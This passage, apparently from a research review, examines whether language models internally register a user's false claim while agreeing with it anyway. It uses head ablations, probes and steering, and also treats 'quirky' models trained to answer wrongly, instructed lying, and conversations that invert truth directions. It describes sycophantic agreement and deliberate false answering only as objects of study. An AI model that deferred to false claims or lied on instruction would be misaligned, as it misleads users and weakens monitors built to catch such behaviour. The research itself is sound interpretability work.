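| Gemma-2-9B | 26 | 16 | 7 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 24 | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34 | 25 | 25 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | 23 | 20 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 40 | 16 | 10 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 72 | 51 | 26 |

In Gemma-2-2B, instructed lying shares six heads with the user-opinion prompts, only one more than the task with no judgement of correctness shares with them. The overlap between instructed lying and the user-opinion prompts is large in Qwen3-8B and Mixtral, but in the other models the comparison with instructed lying is much weaker than the comparison with reading a false statement.

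### Removing the heads

When Pandey zeroed the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, the model's rate of agreement with wrong users rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on true-or-false statements stayed about the same, at 69% before and 70% after. The heads therefore help keep this model from agreeing with wrong users. Pandey had selected them partly for their response to false statements, but the model classifies those statements just as accurately without them, so other components must also be able to detect falsehoods.

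In Qwen3-8B, which agreed with wrong users 100% of the time, zeroing the shared heads instead lowered agreement by 61 points. True-or-false accuracy stayed at 50%, but it was already at chance, so there was no accuracy to lose. The shared heads evidently matter in both models, but they can't be described as an error signal that restrains agreement in both.

Chen and colleagues object that heads found by contrasting correct with incorrect opinions probably reflect truthfulness rather than opinion. A head that carried the user's opinion in the same way whether that opinion was right or wrong would contribute about equally to both averages, so it would not rank highly. Chen and colleagues instead found their opinion heads by comparing a prompt with a wrong opinion to one with no opinion.

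The objection, if correct, damages only part of Pandey's argument. It weakens his conclusion that the heads that detect a false statement also drive agreement with it, which already fits poorly with Gemma-2-2B, where agreement rose without those heads. His claim that the model registers the error still stands, because it depends on heads that reflect truthfulness.

### Whether the signal is there when the model gives in

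Showing that a model detects the user's error but agrees anyway requires finding the signal on the answers where it agrees. Pandey's averages cover all the prompts with a wrong opinion, including those where the model did not agree, which made up 72% for Gemma-2-2B. If the signal had strength 1 whenever the model did not agree and 0 whenever it did, the average would be 0.72, and the heads would still rank highly. The rise in agreement after zeroing the heads would also fit this pattern, since it would come from prompts where the model had not agreed before.

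The signal may also reflect the model's upcoming reply. Pandey passed the shared direction in Gemma through the decoding step and found that one end raised the scores of words like "none" and "nothing", while the other raised those of "yes", "yep" and "agreed". He interprets this as an axis from rejection to endorsement. Both of his formats end just before the model accepts or rejects a claim, so the vector there should contain its inclination towards either response. On this interpretation, the signal would point towards "yes" whenever the model was about to give in, so it would not register an error for the model to override.

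Qwen3-8B offers a better test, although Pandey doesn't present it as one. It agreed with every wrong opinion in the held-out set, so an average over its wrong-opinion prompts should consist almost entirely of cases where it agreed with the user. A probe trained on this model to separate wrong from right opinions could also separate false from true statements, with an AUROC of 0.85. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random false statement above a random true one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model's activations therefore distinguished wrong opinions from right ones even though its replies apparently did not.

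This supports his conclusion more directly than the pooled results from Gemma. But Qwen3-8B would also show 100% agreement and 50% true-or-false accuracy if the measured reply were the same for every prompt. If that came from the way the experiment read the reply, the model might have corrected the user in a full answer. The probe might also be detecting that the model leans less strongly towards "yes" when the user is wrong, which is closer to doubt than to a firm judgement that the claim is false.

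Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, restricted their test to answers that the model had changed to agree with an expert. They asked Llama-3.3-70B science and mathematics questions, first without a user's opinion and then with a short biography of an expert, such as a physics professor, who favoured a particular option. They paired each case in which the model switched to the expert's answer with one in which the expert favoured the model's original answer. Both cases in a pair had the same question and biography, and the model agreed with the expert in both.

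A probe trained on these pairs separated them with an AUROC above 0.95. The model agreed every time, so the probe must have detected something other than agreement. This model's vectors therefore differ between cases where it switches to the expert's answer and cases where it would have given that answer anyway. The difference might mark the answer as wrong, or it might reflect lower confidence, because the expert and the model's own knowledge favour different options when the model switches and the same option when it doesn't.

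Ying and colleagues also tested probes trained on ordinary true and false statements. These did only slightly better than chance on the sycophancy pairs, with an AUROC between about 0.55 and 0.62. This is evidence against the claim that a model detects a user's error through the same mechanism it uses for any other false statement. If the mechanism were the same, these probes should have worked much better.

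The difficulty of the questions may explain some of the failure. The probes were trained on simple claims, such as that Paris is the capital of France, but the sycophancy pairs came from exam questions. Testing the same probes on right and wrong exam answers, with no expert in the prompt, would show how much of the drop comes from the subject matter.

### One truth direction or several

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, also found little connection between truth and deference. They asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B questions, then challenged each answer with a user reply, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" They trained probes on individual attention heads to detect whether the model abandoned a correct answer or kept it. This gave each head a sycophancy direction, which they compared with a truthful direction that earlier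 researchers had used to make models more accurate.

About a third of the top 32 heads were the same for both behaviours. The average cosine between the two directions was −0.22, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. One direction points towards giving in with a false answer and the other towards true answers, so one would expect a negative value if there were some connection. But if both behaviours depended on a single axis, the value should be close to −1.

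The study also tested steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's vectors while it runs. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards truth improved accuracy but left the rate of abandoned answers unchanged. Steering away from sycophancy reduced that rate from 40.7% to 34.4%. The effect was larger in Llama-3.2-3B, where the rate fell from 51.7% to 25.0%.

The cosine is weaker evidence than the steering. Ying and colleagues show that ordinary cosines are poor at predicting whether a probe for one kind of truth will work on another. Two probes can have a cosine near zero and still transfer almost perfectly, because most of the thousands of dimensions hardly vary in the data and contribute only noise. For two probe directions *a* and *b*, they used a corrected version:

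corrected cosine = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

Σ is the covariance of the test data, which gives more weight to directions along which the vectors vary. The corrected cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

Pandey offers an explanation for both negative results. He attributes Genadi and colleagues' low overlap to differences in prompt format. He attributes Ying and colleagues' low scores to fitting probes on whole vectors, which lets them pick up features specific to one task. But the probe that scored 0.85 in Qwen3-8B, and 0.83 and 0.84 in two other models, was itself fitted on whole vectors. A simpler explanation is that the three studies compared different things:

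| Study | First group | Second group | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandey | The user's answer is wrong | The user's answer is right | Whether the user is right |
| Genadi and colleagues | The model drops a correct answer | The model keeps a correct answer | Whether the model gives in |
| Ying and colleagues | The model takes the user's answer over its own | The user's answer is already the model's own | Whether the user's answer matches the model's |

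Pandey's probes transfer, which is unsurprising because telling a wrong user from a right one is almost the same task as telling a false statement from a true one. In Genadi and colleagues' experiment, the user is always wrong to object, so the probes couldn't have learned to detect the user's error. The probes may have partly learned to detect an apology, since the attention heads Genadi and colleagues identified attend closely to phrases like "My apologies" in the model's own reply.

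A model can also carry a signal for giving in to a user when there is no fact to get wrong. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared cases where models gave in on facts with cases where they gave up a neutral stance to endorse a user's opinion. In Gemma-3-12B, a probe trained on the factual cases scored 0.91 on the opinion cases, nearly as high as one trained on opinions. The probe must have detected something other than the model registering a claim as false, possibly the wording of the reply, since the vectors came from the end of the reply. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same transfer scored only 0.61.

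Pandey found that agreement on opinions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, uses many of the same heads as agreement on facts but an almost unrelated direction. He concludes that these heads carry different content for different tasks rather than a shared truth direction. Baez and colleagues' results suggest that the two kinds of agreement are more separate in some models than in others, although their probes measured whether the model gave in, not whether the user was right.

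There may still be one direction that covers both ordinary falsehood and sycophancy. Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all their kinds of truth together, and it performed well on every kind, including the sycophancy pairs. They conclude that models have truth directions of varying generality, some specific to one domain and some shared. But they acknowledge that a probe can also combine several specific signals into one direction that the model never uses as a unit. Steering Llama-3.1-8B along the general direction slightly reduced its preference for correct answers over wrong ones, while steering along most of the specific directions increased it. The general direction could be useful for monitoring a model even if the model doesn't rely on it.

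### Larger models

Pandey also used the logit lens to look for a late override in three models of different sizes. At each layer he measured how strongly the lens favoured the correct reply over its opposite. He then subtracted the average for prompts where the model gave in from the average for prompts where it resisted.

| Model | Largest gap | Gap at the final layer | Excess over the final gap |
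|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20.12 (layer 19 of 26) | 8.87 | 127% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.60 (layer 30 of 32) | 3.49 | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.86 (final layer) | 1.86 | 0% |

He interprets the excess as a sign that the two smaller models reach the correct answer and then override it. He thinks the override in the 70B model is spread over many components and no longer shows up as a separate event.

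The gap can't establish this, because it measures the difference between two groups of prompts and not the correct reply's lead in each. A gap of 20 at layer 19 could mean that the correct reply leads by 22 when the model resists and by 2 when it gives in. It could equally mean that the correct reply leads by 10 when the model resists and trails by 10 when it gives in, which would leave later layers nothing to override. A late override should tend to produce the opposite pattern. If the model favoured the correct reply on all the prompts and later layers reversed only some of them, the gap would be small in the middle layers and largest at the end.

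So the 127% is poor evidence for an override in Gemma-2-2B, and the 0% is poor evidence that larger models lack one. The three models also come from different families, so they differ in more than size.

The rest of the evidence shows no clear trend with model size in how well models register errors. The fraction of heads that are shared is 87% at 2 billion parameters, 40% at 14 billion and 79% in Llama-3.1-70B. Ordinary truth probes scored about as poorly on Ying and colleagues' sycophancy pairs in the 70B Llama model (0.62) as in the 8B one (0.59).

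The importance of a few heads does change. In Llama-3.1-70B, Pandey replaced the outputs of 57 shared heads with their averages, and agreement rose by 3.5 points, with a confidence interval from −10 to +17. Removing the entire direction that separates wrong from right opinions raised it by 10.5 points. He suggests that large models have redundant pathways, so other heads compensate.

### Training a model to resist

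Llama-3.3-70B has the same base weights as Llama-3.1-70B but newer assistant training. Agreement with wrong users fell from 39% in the older model to 3.5% in the newer one, but the number of shared heads changed little, from 57 to 51 of the top 72. Removing the direction that separates wrong from right opinions raised agreement by 10.5 points in the older model and 27 points in the newer one.

Pandey concludes that the training masked the mechanism behind deference without removing it. The same numbers also fit a more favourable account, in which both versions had the error signal and training taught the model to act on it. The newer model would then rely more on the difference between a wrong user and a right one, and would lose much of its ability to resist wrong users without that difference.

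A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. Pandey trained Mistral-7B on 1,000 pairs of good and bad replies to correct users who were wrong and agree with those who were right. On new questions, agreement with wrong users fell from 28% to 2%, while his probes transferred from user errors to false statements almost exactly as well as before. The training questions couldn't have taught the model the answers to the new ones, so if it still agreed with users who were right, it must already have known enough to judge most of the false claims it used to accept. Ignorance is therefore an unlikely explanation for its earlier agreement, but the model may not have judged those claims at the time.

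Ying and colleagues found a less favourable effect of training. In the 70B Llama model, ordinary truth probes scored 0.74 on the sycophancy pairs before assistant training and 0.62 after it. Both results can be true, because the same heads can remain important while the directions they write along change. A monitor built on ordinary true and false statements could therefore become less sensitive to deference after assistant training, even if the heads that respond to errors are still there.

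### When the user can't see the answer

These internal measurements all come from open-weight models. Shapira and colleagues tested four commercial models from 2026: GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They told each model either that the user would see its reply or that only an independent grader would. In both conditions, they said that the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's false claim shifted the models' answers by a similar amount in both.

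If these models had detected the error and agreed only to please the user, they should have given the correct answer more often in private. They didn't, which counts against that motive, but they could still have represented the user's claim as false. That representation could have had too little influence on the answer, regardless of who would read it.

Shapira and colleagues also zeroed a very small set of weights that support deference in open-weight models. This made the models less deferential to users and left most other abilities intact, but it also made them less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. So if some mechanism overrides a model's signal that a claim is false, it at least partly overlaps with the mechanism that lets the model accept a correction when its own answer is wrong.

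## Whether middle layers keep the truth when the context changes

Researchers train most truth probes on prompts in which nobody is pushing the model towards a wrong answer. Using such a probe when someone is pushing the model assumes that it represents truth the same way in both cases. A hopeful rule is that this assumption is safe in the middle layers, so a probe trained there on answers researchers can check should keep detecting the truth even when the model outputs something else.

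### Alice's answers and Bob's answers

The rule comes from Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They took eight open models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters and trained each one further on twelve tasks separately, producing 96 models. Each task had two possible answers. They trained the models to answer correctly if the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make one particular kind of mistake for each task if "Bob" appeared. For example, Bob accepts a sum when its first digit is one too high, such as 25 + 16 = 51, and he places a city in the Northern hemisphere if it lies in the Eastern one.

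They then trained a linear probe at every layer on Alice's prompts and applied it to Bob's. Since Alice's answers are correct, a probe trained on her prompts could learn to read either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give. The two differ on Bob's prompts, so testing the probe there shows which one it learned.

The early layers gave little signal of any kind. Probes on the middle layers mostly went on reporting the correct answer while the model gave Bob's. Probes on later layers were less predictable and sometimes followed Bob. Mallen and colleagues therefore proposed using the earliest layer *l* that satisfies

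AUROC(l) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 · (best AUROC of any layer − 0.5)

with both values measured on the kind of prompt the probe was trained on. If the best layer scores 0.90, the threshold is 0.88, and one picks the first layer that reaches it.

To express how well this works, they calculated how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance a probe recovers:

share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

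The floor and ceiling are the scores of two last-layer probes against the correct answers. The floor probe was trained on Bob's prompts to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling probe was trained on Alice's prompts to predict the correct answers. The best method, which reads the model's vectors after each of the two possible answers, recovered 89% of the gap between the two scores.

In a harder test, they trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This is closer to the intended use, since people would want such a probe for questions they can't check themselves. The best method scored 0.79, with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, and so recovered about 75% of the gap. The share varied by task, from 92% for the sentiment of product reviews to 40% for science questions. (This leaves out the tasks about capitals and book authors,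 where the floor and the ceiling were so close together that the share means little.)

### What is special about the middle

The truth is still readable from the last layer on Bob's prompts. When Mallen and colleagues trained a probe on those prompts with the correct answers as labels, its last-layer AUROC was about 0.862, and the equivalent figure for Alice's prompts was 0.867. So the later layers erase almost nothing, but a probe trained on Alice's prompts becomes less reliable on Bob's with depth. A likely reason is that the model's upcoming answer becomes easier to read in later layers, and such a probe can rely on it instead of the truth.

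The middle layers also seem to contain Bob's mistakes. Probes trained on Bob's answers and applied to Alice's prompts did not follow the model's output either. Mallen and colleagues take this as evidence that both characters' answers are readable whichever name is in the prompt. If so, a middle layer has no single answer to trust, because the researcher's choice of training labels determines whether a probe finds Alice's answer or Bob's.

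It is also unclear how much the model relies on the information that middle-layer probes read. Mallen and colleagues reflected the model's vectors across the boundary between a probe's "true" and "false" sides. Doing this in the middle layers changed the output relatively little. They caution that the model may handle such edits poorly, so the small effect doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the information.

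### A trained mistake and a persuaded one

The correct sum may be readable in the addition task partly because Bob's mistakes depend on it. To accept 51 as the sum of 25 and 16, a model more or less has to work out 41 first. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the best method also worked on tasks where Bob's mistakes don't require the right answer. It recovered 98% of the gap in a task where Bob decides whether one sentence contradicts another by checking for words like "not" and "never", and 91% in the hemisphere task, where Bob only needs the longitude.

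The training itself is a better reason for caution. The same weights had to produce Alice's answers as well as Bob's, so the model had to retain the correct answers. The training also made only small changes to the model, through a limited number of extra parameters. When Mallen and colleagues retrained all the weights instead, the share recovered in the harder test fell from 76% to 69% (leaving out the largest model).

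In four of the twelve tasks, the question is what Bob *thinks*, for example whether he thinks a given city is in the Northern hemisphere, so "yes" may be a correct report about Bob. People routinely keep track of both what is true and what someone else believes, and it isn't concealment when a model represents both.

Persuasion differs in most of these respects. A user's claim is at least nominally evidence about the question, whereas the name "Bob" is no evidence about any city. The model also responds to the claim without having been trained on thousands of examples that pair it with a fixed mistake. The persuasion experiments suggest that a user's argument changes which answer the model retrieves. Under this kind of pressure, the ordinary truth probes that Ying and colleagues tested did only slightly better than chance.

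An explicit order to lie falls between the two. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, told models to judge statements incorrectly. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on simple statements dropped from 97% to 10%. Probes predicted its "True" or "False" reply best at around layer 14 of 32. Long and colleagues suggest that the factual signal remains while later layers change the output word.

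Their probes can't establish this. Each probe learned to predict the model's reply under one type of instruction. When a model nearly always replies with the opposite of the truth, a probe that predicts the reply also predicts the truth with the sign reversed, so its success doesn't show whether the layer represents the truth or the reply. Bob's mistakes avoid this problem because they aren't simple reversals. The same study found that the instruction to lie changed the model's internal features most sharply around layers 10 to 15, which is earlier than we would expect if the switch happens in late layers.

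### Opposite day

The strongest evidence against the rule comes from a Google DeepMind study of truth directions, *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked Gemma 3 27B yes/no questions, filled in each possible answer in turn, and read the model's vector at the word "Yes" or "No". They could then compare how the model represents the right and wrong answers, regardless of which one it would have given.

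They trained a probe to separate right from wrong answers to general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. For a set of questions *q*, each with a right answer a⁺ and a wrong answer a⁻, they defined

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

where φ is the probe's score, higher for answers on the "factual" side. Here is an invented example with two questions about chakras, the energy centres of Indian spiritual traditions:

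| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: "Do chakras show up on a medical scan?" | 2.0 | −1.5 | 3.5 |
| Before: "Did the idea of chakras originate in India?" | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| After: "Do chakras show up on a medical scan?" | −1.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| After: "Did the idea of chakras originate in India?" | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

The margin falls from 5.0 to −1.5. A negative margin means that wrong answers score higher overall, though the last row shows that not every question has flipped.

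In a preliminary test, Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should reverse its answers, then added two examples. The margin on new general questions became negative, and a similar direction for ethical and unethical answers also flipped. This shows that a probe can separate true from false well in ordinary prompts and still have learned something else, perhaps which answer the model is supposed to give.

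So they retrained the probe on ordinary and opposite-day prompts together, labelling each answer by whether it was really true. The retrained probe found a direction that separated true answers from false ones on both kinds of prompt. The opposite-day prompt had therefore not removed the information, and the original probe had used the wrong direction. Without their later results, this would have supported the rule, or at least its use with probes trained on a wider range of prompts.

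### Conversations that turn answers around

They then replayed two conversations generated by other models, as though Gemma had taken part in them. In one, the assistant discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it promotes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Even with the retrained direction, the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative, while the margin for general facts stayed roughly the same.

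Gemma's actual answers changed as well. The table gives its accuracy in per cent:

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

The consciousness result needs some care because it depends on the assumption that the model has no subjective experience, which people dispute. The reversal was complete on the chakras questions, which are less contentious.

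Lampinen and colleagues checked the model layer by layer and found no stretch where the original answers appeared before the inverted ones. Factuality becomes readable to the probe about a third of the way up, and the answers to the topic questions are already inverted at that point. They stay inverted, with some variation, through the later layers, so moving the probe down a few layers wouldn't recover the original answers.

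Several variations help to explain what drives the change:

- Having the conversation with Gemma itself, instead of replaying one, gave similar results.
- In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the readings swung back and forth with the speaker.
- When the model wrote a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, questions on that subject hardly moved. A story about a language model becoming conscious had more effect, but still much less than the conversations.
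- After one extra exchange in which the assistant criticised its own claims about chakras, the readings moved back towards the facts, though not all the way.

There is less evidence from other models. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed somewhat weaker reversals and the 4-billion one hardly any, which may only mean that the small model makes less use of a long conversation. Outside the Gemma family, only the opposite-day flip was reproduced, in Qwen3 14B. That model scored 52.2% on the consciousness questions before any conversation, so there was no reliable baseline for measuring a change. The only evidence that the effect occurs across model families is therefore the opposite-day flip, which retraining the probe had fixed in Gemma.

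### Premises and personas

A truth direction can shift even without a conversation. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) put one or two premises before a claim and measured how much a probe's reading of the claim changed. For one probe on Llama2-7b, trained on claims without premises, the average probability that a claim was true rose from 0.50 to 0.78 after supporting premises and fell to 0.24 after contradicting ones.

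A belief should respond to evidence in this way. But replacing the premises with random characters or unrelated statements typically moved the same probe about as much as the real premises did. Training the probe on claims with premises reduced this error but didn't eliminate it. The middle-layer rule needs a layer where a probe beats chance and ignores the premises. Schouten and colleagues looked for such a layer, but there didn't seem to be one.

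A one-sentence instruction can change whether a truth classifier labels a controversial claim as true. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, trained three kinds of truth classifier on uncontroversial statements and then told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican. The classifiers stayed mostly accurate on ordinary facts, though one dropped from 97% to 88% accuracy under the conservative persona. But for controversial claims that liberals usually endorse, the linear probe's median probability of truth was 86% with no persona, 98% with the liberal persona, and well below 50% with the conservative one.

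Kozlowski and colleagues offer some support for probing earlier layers. In a separate analysis of how the model relates words like "liberal" and "good", the pattern matching each persona appeared only in the second half of the model's layers. A truth probe on an earlier layer might therefore avoid the political slant. It would still have to read truth reliably at that depth, and in Gemma the inversion was present from the first layer where anything could be read.

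### When role-play leaves the truth direction alone

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found much more stability. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin and tested it on claims the figure would have accepted but that are now known to be false, for example that light waves travel through a substance called the ether. Prompting and light training on answers written in character both produced convincing characters, but neither moved these false claims far towards the region where the probe places true statements.

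More intensive training moved them further. The scale in this table puts the average false statement at 0 and the average true one at 1:

| Training | Shift towards "true" | Stands by the false claim when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Answers written in character | 0.05 | 14% |
| Training on a character's worldview and self-descriptions | 0.12 | 62% |
| Training on narrowly harmful data, which makes a model broadly malicious | 0.28 | 56% |

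The last row uses different claims, such as denials of historical atrocities. Training can leave a model's representation of truth nearly intact, as it did with Bob, or shift it substantially. The training in the last row also rotated the truth direction, leaving a cosine similarity of about 0.58 with the original, so Sturgeon and colleagues had to train new probes for those models.

Two differences between the studies may explain why the Darwin prompt left the readings in place while the chakras conversation inverted them. The first is that Sturgeon and colleagues' prompts described a character without arguing for the claims under test, whereas Gemma's conversations were about the subjects of the test questions. The second is that Lampinen and colleagues measure whether the wrong answer outranks the right one, while Sturgeon and colleagues measure how far a false claim has moved towards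 the true ones. A wrong answer could outrank a right one while both remained on the "false" side.

They also report a result that conflicts with the middle-layer rule. When they presented the statements in chat format, a probe trained on plain text still worked at layer 56 of the 80-layer Llama model, with an AUROC of 0.92, but fell to chance at layers 24 to 30. The deeper layer was more dependable in this case, where only the formatting of the context changed.

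Some claims may also be easier to dislodge than others. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, define the stability of a claim P as

γ(P) = (number of other claims x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of other claims x)

Each x is a claim that the model, according to a probe, doesn't reject, and t is the lowest probability at which the probe counts a claim as believed. Probing sentences of the form "Given x, P" gives an estimate of Pr(P | x). If the probe still counts "Oslo is in Norway" as believed for 88 out of 100 such x, the stability of that belief is 0.88.

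That was the typical value for the locations of cities across twelve models, compared with 0.71 for medical facts and 0.74 for the meanings of words. Dies and colleagues then challenged the models repeatedly in conversation. Among claims that the probe rated equally probable, the less stable ones moved more in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. This may partly explain why general facts held in Gemma and claims about chakras didn't. The model had answered only 77.8% of the chakras questions correctly to begin with, so it had learned them less well.

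### What flipped in the chakras conversation

The model's belief may have changed, since its answers changed along with its internal readings. Schouten and colleagues also have some evidence that truth directions affect the inferences a model draws. When they moved a premise towards "false" along such a direction in Llama2-13b, the probability of a claim that followed from it dropped by up to about ten percentage points. But in the staged argument, the readings reversed whenever the speaker switched, and such easy reversals count against a change of belief. We wouldn't say that a debater who argues both sides changes their mind with every speech.

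Lampinen and colleagues prefer to say that the model represents what is true for the role it is playing. This fits both the staged argument and the weak effect of stories, since a narrator doesn't have to hold the views it describes. On this account, general facts survive because even someone who believes in chakras knows that sound doesn't travel through a vacuum. Sturgeon and colleagues' results are harder to explain this way, because a model playing Darwin should have represented the ether as real. The helpful assistant is also a role, so if the account is right, readings from an empty prompt would show what that character holds true, and there would be no special reason to count that as the model's own belief.

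The probe may also never have measured belief. The first opposite-day probe evidently didn't, and retraining it ruled out only one alternative. The new direction might track whether an answer is consistent with what the assistant has said so far. This consistency matches the truth in ordinary prompts, and the retraining cancels its effect on opposite day. Schouten and colleagues' result with random characters also suggests that the probe doesn't measure belief, because a string of nonsense gives no reason to believe or doubt anything.

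In Bob's last layer, a probe trained on Alice's prompts could go wrong even though one trained on Bob's could still read the truth. Lampinen and colleagues included opposite-day prompts in their probe's training data, but not the chakras conversation. To check whether the same thing happened there, one could train a probe on half the chakras questions inside that conversation and test it on the other half. If it read the correct answers, the original answers would have survived along a direction that the fixed probe missed, and it would seem premature to say the belief had changed. If it failed, the result would be harder to interpret, because the answers might be gone or there might be too few questions to find them.

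## Tests for which representation is a belief

A probe that separates true statements from false ones may have learned to detect something else, such as whether an answer fits what the assistant has said so far, so probe accuracy alone isn't enough to identify which internal state is the model's belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They ask whether a representation plays the role in a model that belief plays in a person, and whether calling it a belief helps people understand the model. All four come in degrees, so a representation can be more or less like a belief.

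### Accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use

*Accuracy* means that the decoded answers are mostly right on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs. If a model has beliefs, true beliefs should help explain why it performs so well. The philosopher Donald Davidson similarly argued that we can't make sense of a speaker unless we start by assuming that most of her beliefs are true. This assumption applies to questions such as whether it is raining, but not to questions about monetary policy.

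Researchers can train probes only on settled claims, and on those claims truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined Azaria and Mitchell's method, which selected probes for accuracy alone. The training data included sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations like "Paris is not the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations to a dataset of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when they also trained the probes on other negated sentences. A probe that detected only whether "Paris" and "capital of France" belong together could fail in this way.

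*Coherence* requires the readings to be consistent with one another and to stay the same when a sentence is reworded. If a probe classified "seven is larger than two" as true and "two is smaller than or equal to seven" as false, nobody could say what the model believed about the two numbers. A probe that works on "Paris is in France" and on "Proust was a French author" should also work on combinations of them, such as the two joined by "and".

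Researchers can test coherence without knowing the right answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "not even" should add up to 1. Burns and colleagues trained probes largely on this principle, with a penalty of

(1 − p(statement) − p(negation))²

Herrmann and Levinstein also found these probes fragile, and point out that many things besides belief are coherent. If most Westerners believe a claim, they mostly reject its negation, so a probe for "most Westerners believe this" would also avoid the penalty.

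*Uniformity* means that the same decoding method works for claims about cities, numbers and job candidates. Without it, nobody could use a probe to find out what a model believes about a subject where people don't know the answer. Uniformity isn't enough by itself, because a probe for sentence length could also work on every subject.

In its extreme form, the uniformity criterion requires one direction at one layer to represent truth for every sentence, but Herrmann and Levinstein accept a looser version. They cite a finding by Marks and Tegmark that truth probes work better at later layers as sentences become logically more complex, perhaps because a model has to judge A and B separately before it can judge "A and B". The method would still be uniform if a theory predicted which layer to probe for each kind of sentence, so the layer that holds the model's belief may depend on the kind of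 claim.

*Use* requires the model to rely on the representation, in a role that suits a belief, to produce its output. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate this with a prompt in which it is raining and the model must recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers pushed the internal vector for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model then recommended the newspaper, that would be evidence that the representation guided the recommendation.

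Models use many representations that aren't beliefs. For example, a model that reads "People" uses a representation of grammatical number to predict "are" instead of "is". The appropriate use of grammatical number is easy to specify, but the appropriate use of a belief depends on what else the model is doing. A model that tries to deceive someone also does better with true beliefs, though its output will look quite different from an honest model's. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that no comprehensive test of use exists yet.

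Researchers and philosophers have defended or implied at least six candidates for the belief. In the invented Canberra trace, where "Canberra" leads at layer 20 and "Sydney" at the output, the candidates give different results:

| Candidate | What the model believes in the invented trace |
|---|---|
| The final layer | Sydney |
| The most accurate layer | Canberra |
| Whatever the output causally depends on | Unknown until someone intervenes |
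| Whatever the model could report | Unknown until someone intervenes |
| The answer given without pressure | Canberra |
| No single layer | Depends on what else the model would say and do |

### The final layer

Treating a model's output probabilities as its degrees of confidence implies that the belief is in the final layer. This layer meets the use criterion in a minimal sense, since the model computes the next token from that layer's representation alone. But the layer's function is to select a token, and many tokens aren't claims about anything.

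In an experiment at the AI company Anthropic, reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", a range of earlier layers decoded to "orange", while the final layers decoded to "edly", which was the rest of the word and not a belief.

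They used a new tool called the Jacobian lens, which refines the logit lens:

lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_l h_l))

J_l = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t

The derivative measures how a small change to the layer-*l* vector at one position would change the last layer's vector at the same position or a later one. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this derivative over positions in a thousand prompts to get J_l. Averaging picks out words that the model is generally ready to output, now or later. The logit lens is the special case in which J_l leaves the vector unchanged.

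In roughly the first third of the model, the readings were mostly noise. From about 38% to 92% of the way up, they showed abstract content that persisted from one token to the next. Above that, they became predictions of the next token. Gurnee and colleagues call these last layers "motor" layers, by analogy with the parts of the brain that control movement.

The final layer's probabilities also do badly on coherence. The model divides probability among "Sydney", "The", "It" and every other way of beginning a reply, so the probability of "Sydney" isn't the probability that Sydney is the capital. Asking a true-or-false question helps, but the user's opinion can influence which word the model picks. The final layer may still have beliefs, but they needn't match its top-scoring token. Mallen and colleagues could read the truth there with a suitable probe even when their models gave Bob's wrong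 answers.

### The layer that is most often right

Halawi and colleagues conjecture that a model knows the right answer but outputs a wrong one. This conjecture gives special weight to the layer that performs best, as does any method that picks the layer with the best truth probe. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) tested 16 open models and found that the truth signal is often concentrated in the third quarter of a model's depth, which would be layers 17 to 24 in a 32-layer model.

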